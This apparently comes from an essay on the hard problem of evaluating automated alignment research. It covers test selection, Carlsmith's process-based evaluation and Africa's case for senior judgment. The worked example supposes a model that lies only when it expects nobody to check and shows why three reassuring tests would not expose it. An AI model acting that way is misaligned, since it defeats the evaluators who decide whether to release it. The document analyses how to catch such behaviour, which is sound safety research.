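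A footnote in the paper lists steering a body of research as another task that is hard to supervise, because somebody has to judge which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. A reviewer can look for errors in existing studies but may still miss a problem because nobody ran the study that would have revealed it. The paper also considers basing an assessment on a few key studies. This would make correlations easier to follow, but people would have to trust whoever picked the studies.

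### Twenty explanations and three tests

Suppose a model has answered honestly in every trial so far, and a safety team wants to know why before the company releases it. An agent proposes 20 explanations, each with a test, but the team can run only three of the tests.

Fourteen of the explanations are reassuring. For instance, the model may have learned a general habit of honesty during training. The other six are unsettling, such as the possibility that the model is honest only when it expects somebody to check its answers.

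The team picks three reassuring explanations familiar from earlier papers. It asks the model about new topics, rewords old questions, and has simulated users hint that they prefer a flattering answer. The model is honest every time. The team designs the tests well, runs them correctly and reports them accurately.

But a model that lies only when it expects nobody to check would also pass, because all three tests look like checks. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the model had this flaw, and that four of the six unsettling tests would expose it by removing the signs of checking. The three chosen tests could not have exposed it, so the chance is still 20%.

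An executive reads in the report that three explanations were tested and all three were supported. If she assumes these three were a fair sample of the 20, she will think the tests had about an even chance of exposing the flaw, and will lower her estimate of the risk to 11%. That estimate is too low, even though each test was sound.

| Tests | Chance of exposing the flaw, if it exists | Risk that remains if the model passes |
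|---|---|---|
| Three reassuring | 0% | 20% |
| Three at random from all 20 | 51% | 11% |
| Three reassuring, plus one at random from the other 17 | 24% | 16% |
| Three reassuring, plus one at random from the six unsettling | 67% | 8% |

A random fourth test would add a little to this one assessment. If the model has the flaw, the test would have a 24% chance of exposing it, and a pass would lower the risk of the flaw from 20% to 16%. Random tests are more useful to a team that makes many assessments. If ten models with such a flaw were assessed this way, there would be a 93% chance of exposing the flaw in at least one of them, and the team would learn that its usual choice of tests was missing something.

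The team would do even better to test one of the unsettling explanations, if it can tell which ones they are. Choosing at random covers the explanations that look reassuring but aren't, and it helps when the team has convinced itself that every unsettling explanation is far-fetched. Neither approach helps if the agent left the right explanation off its list.

The team could correct the executive's mistake without running another test. If it listed all 20 explanations in the report and explained how it chose three to test, she could see that it had tested none of the unsettling ones.

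### Judging the work and whoever produced it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can evaluate this kind of work. He points out that they can judge the process that produced the research as well as the research itself. To check whether a physics textbook is accurate, for example, people can work through its claims or find out who wrote it and how it was reviewed, and most do some of both.

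Researchers can study an AI system's process by giving it problems whose answers they can check. If they can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the system on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. A good result is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. Carlsmith notes that this fails if the system is deliberately misleading the researchers, so they also need ways to detect scheming.

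He also thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where experiments limit how far people can go wrong. He worries more about conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have to evaluate the work by thinking and arguing. He proposes automating the experimental research and using it to improve how people judge the conceptual work. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those readers find the mistakes.

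Such experiments would partly address the worry about undetected errors by measuring which errors people miss, but they would not provide a safe way to learn from a wrong release decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task that nobody can grade. Carlsmith himself accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody must combine different kinds of evidence into one risk estimate. He also says that conceptual work can help decide which experiments to prioritize.

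Carlsmith's approach could apply to that decision too. A laboratory could have its researchers and its models rank explanations for questions that an experiment will answer within weeks, test some low-ranked explanations alongside the favourites, and see whose favourites do best. Those who ranked best would have earned some trust on questions whose answers can't be scored. But that trust should be limited, because a release decision creates a temptation to prefer reassuring explanations, and this temptation may be absent when nothing depends on the answer.

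### The case for senior judgment

Another reply is that good judgment is scarce, so the people who have it should direct more of the work. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over well-specified work, such as running a planned experiment. The skills that remain scarce are turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. For instance, it is hard to define deception precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing.

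Africa expects AI to help by proposing, say, 20 ways to make a question precise for a person to choose from. In March 2026 he thought this might roughly double what researchers achieve on such work, but that AI would not replace their judgment within 18 months. He recommends that funders stop paying for more people to run experiments and instead invest heavily in senior researchers with good taste.

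The earlier model of a laboratory supports part of this, since better judgment is worth more when there are more candidates to choose from. The evidence that senior researchers have better judgment is much weaker. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on making questions precise thin, and has low confidence in his recommendation to hire many people with good taste. He also says that the judgment he values most is his team's main work. Baig and colleagues' study measured only whether researchers agreed, so it doesn't help to identify who has good taste.

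Africa acknowledges that AI may be able to replace taste by searching through many possibilities. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the human experts on TasteVal is consistent with this, but those tasks had measurable outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about the choices Africa discusses.

When a few senior people have more influence, any preference they share also affects more of the research. If one person picks from 20 versions of a question, the other 19 will probably go untested, however good that person's reasons are. Several senior researchers could instead choose separately before discussing their choices. Discussion would still help them catch misreadings, but they need not settle every disagreement before spending the budget. When two of them disagree because they expect different results, running the experiment may be more useful than persuading one of them to give way.
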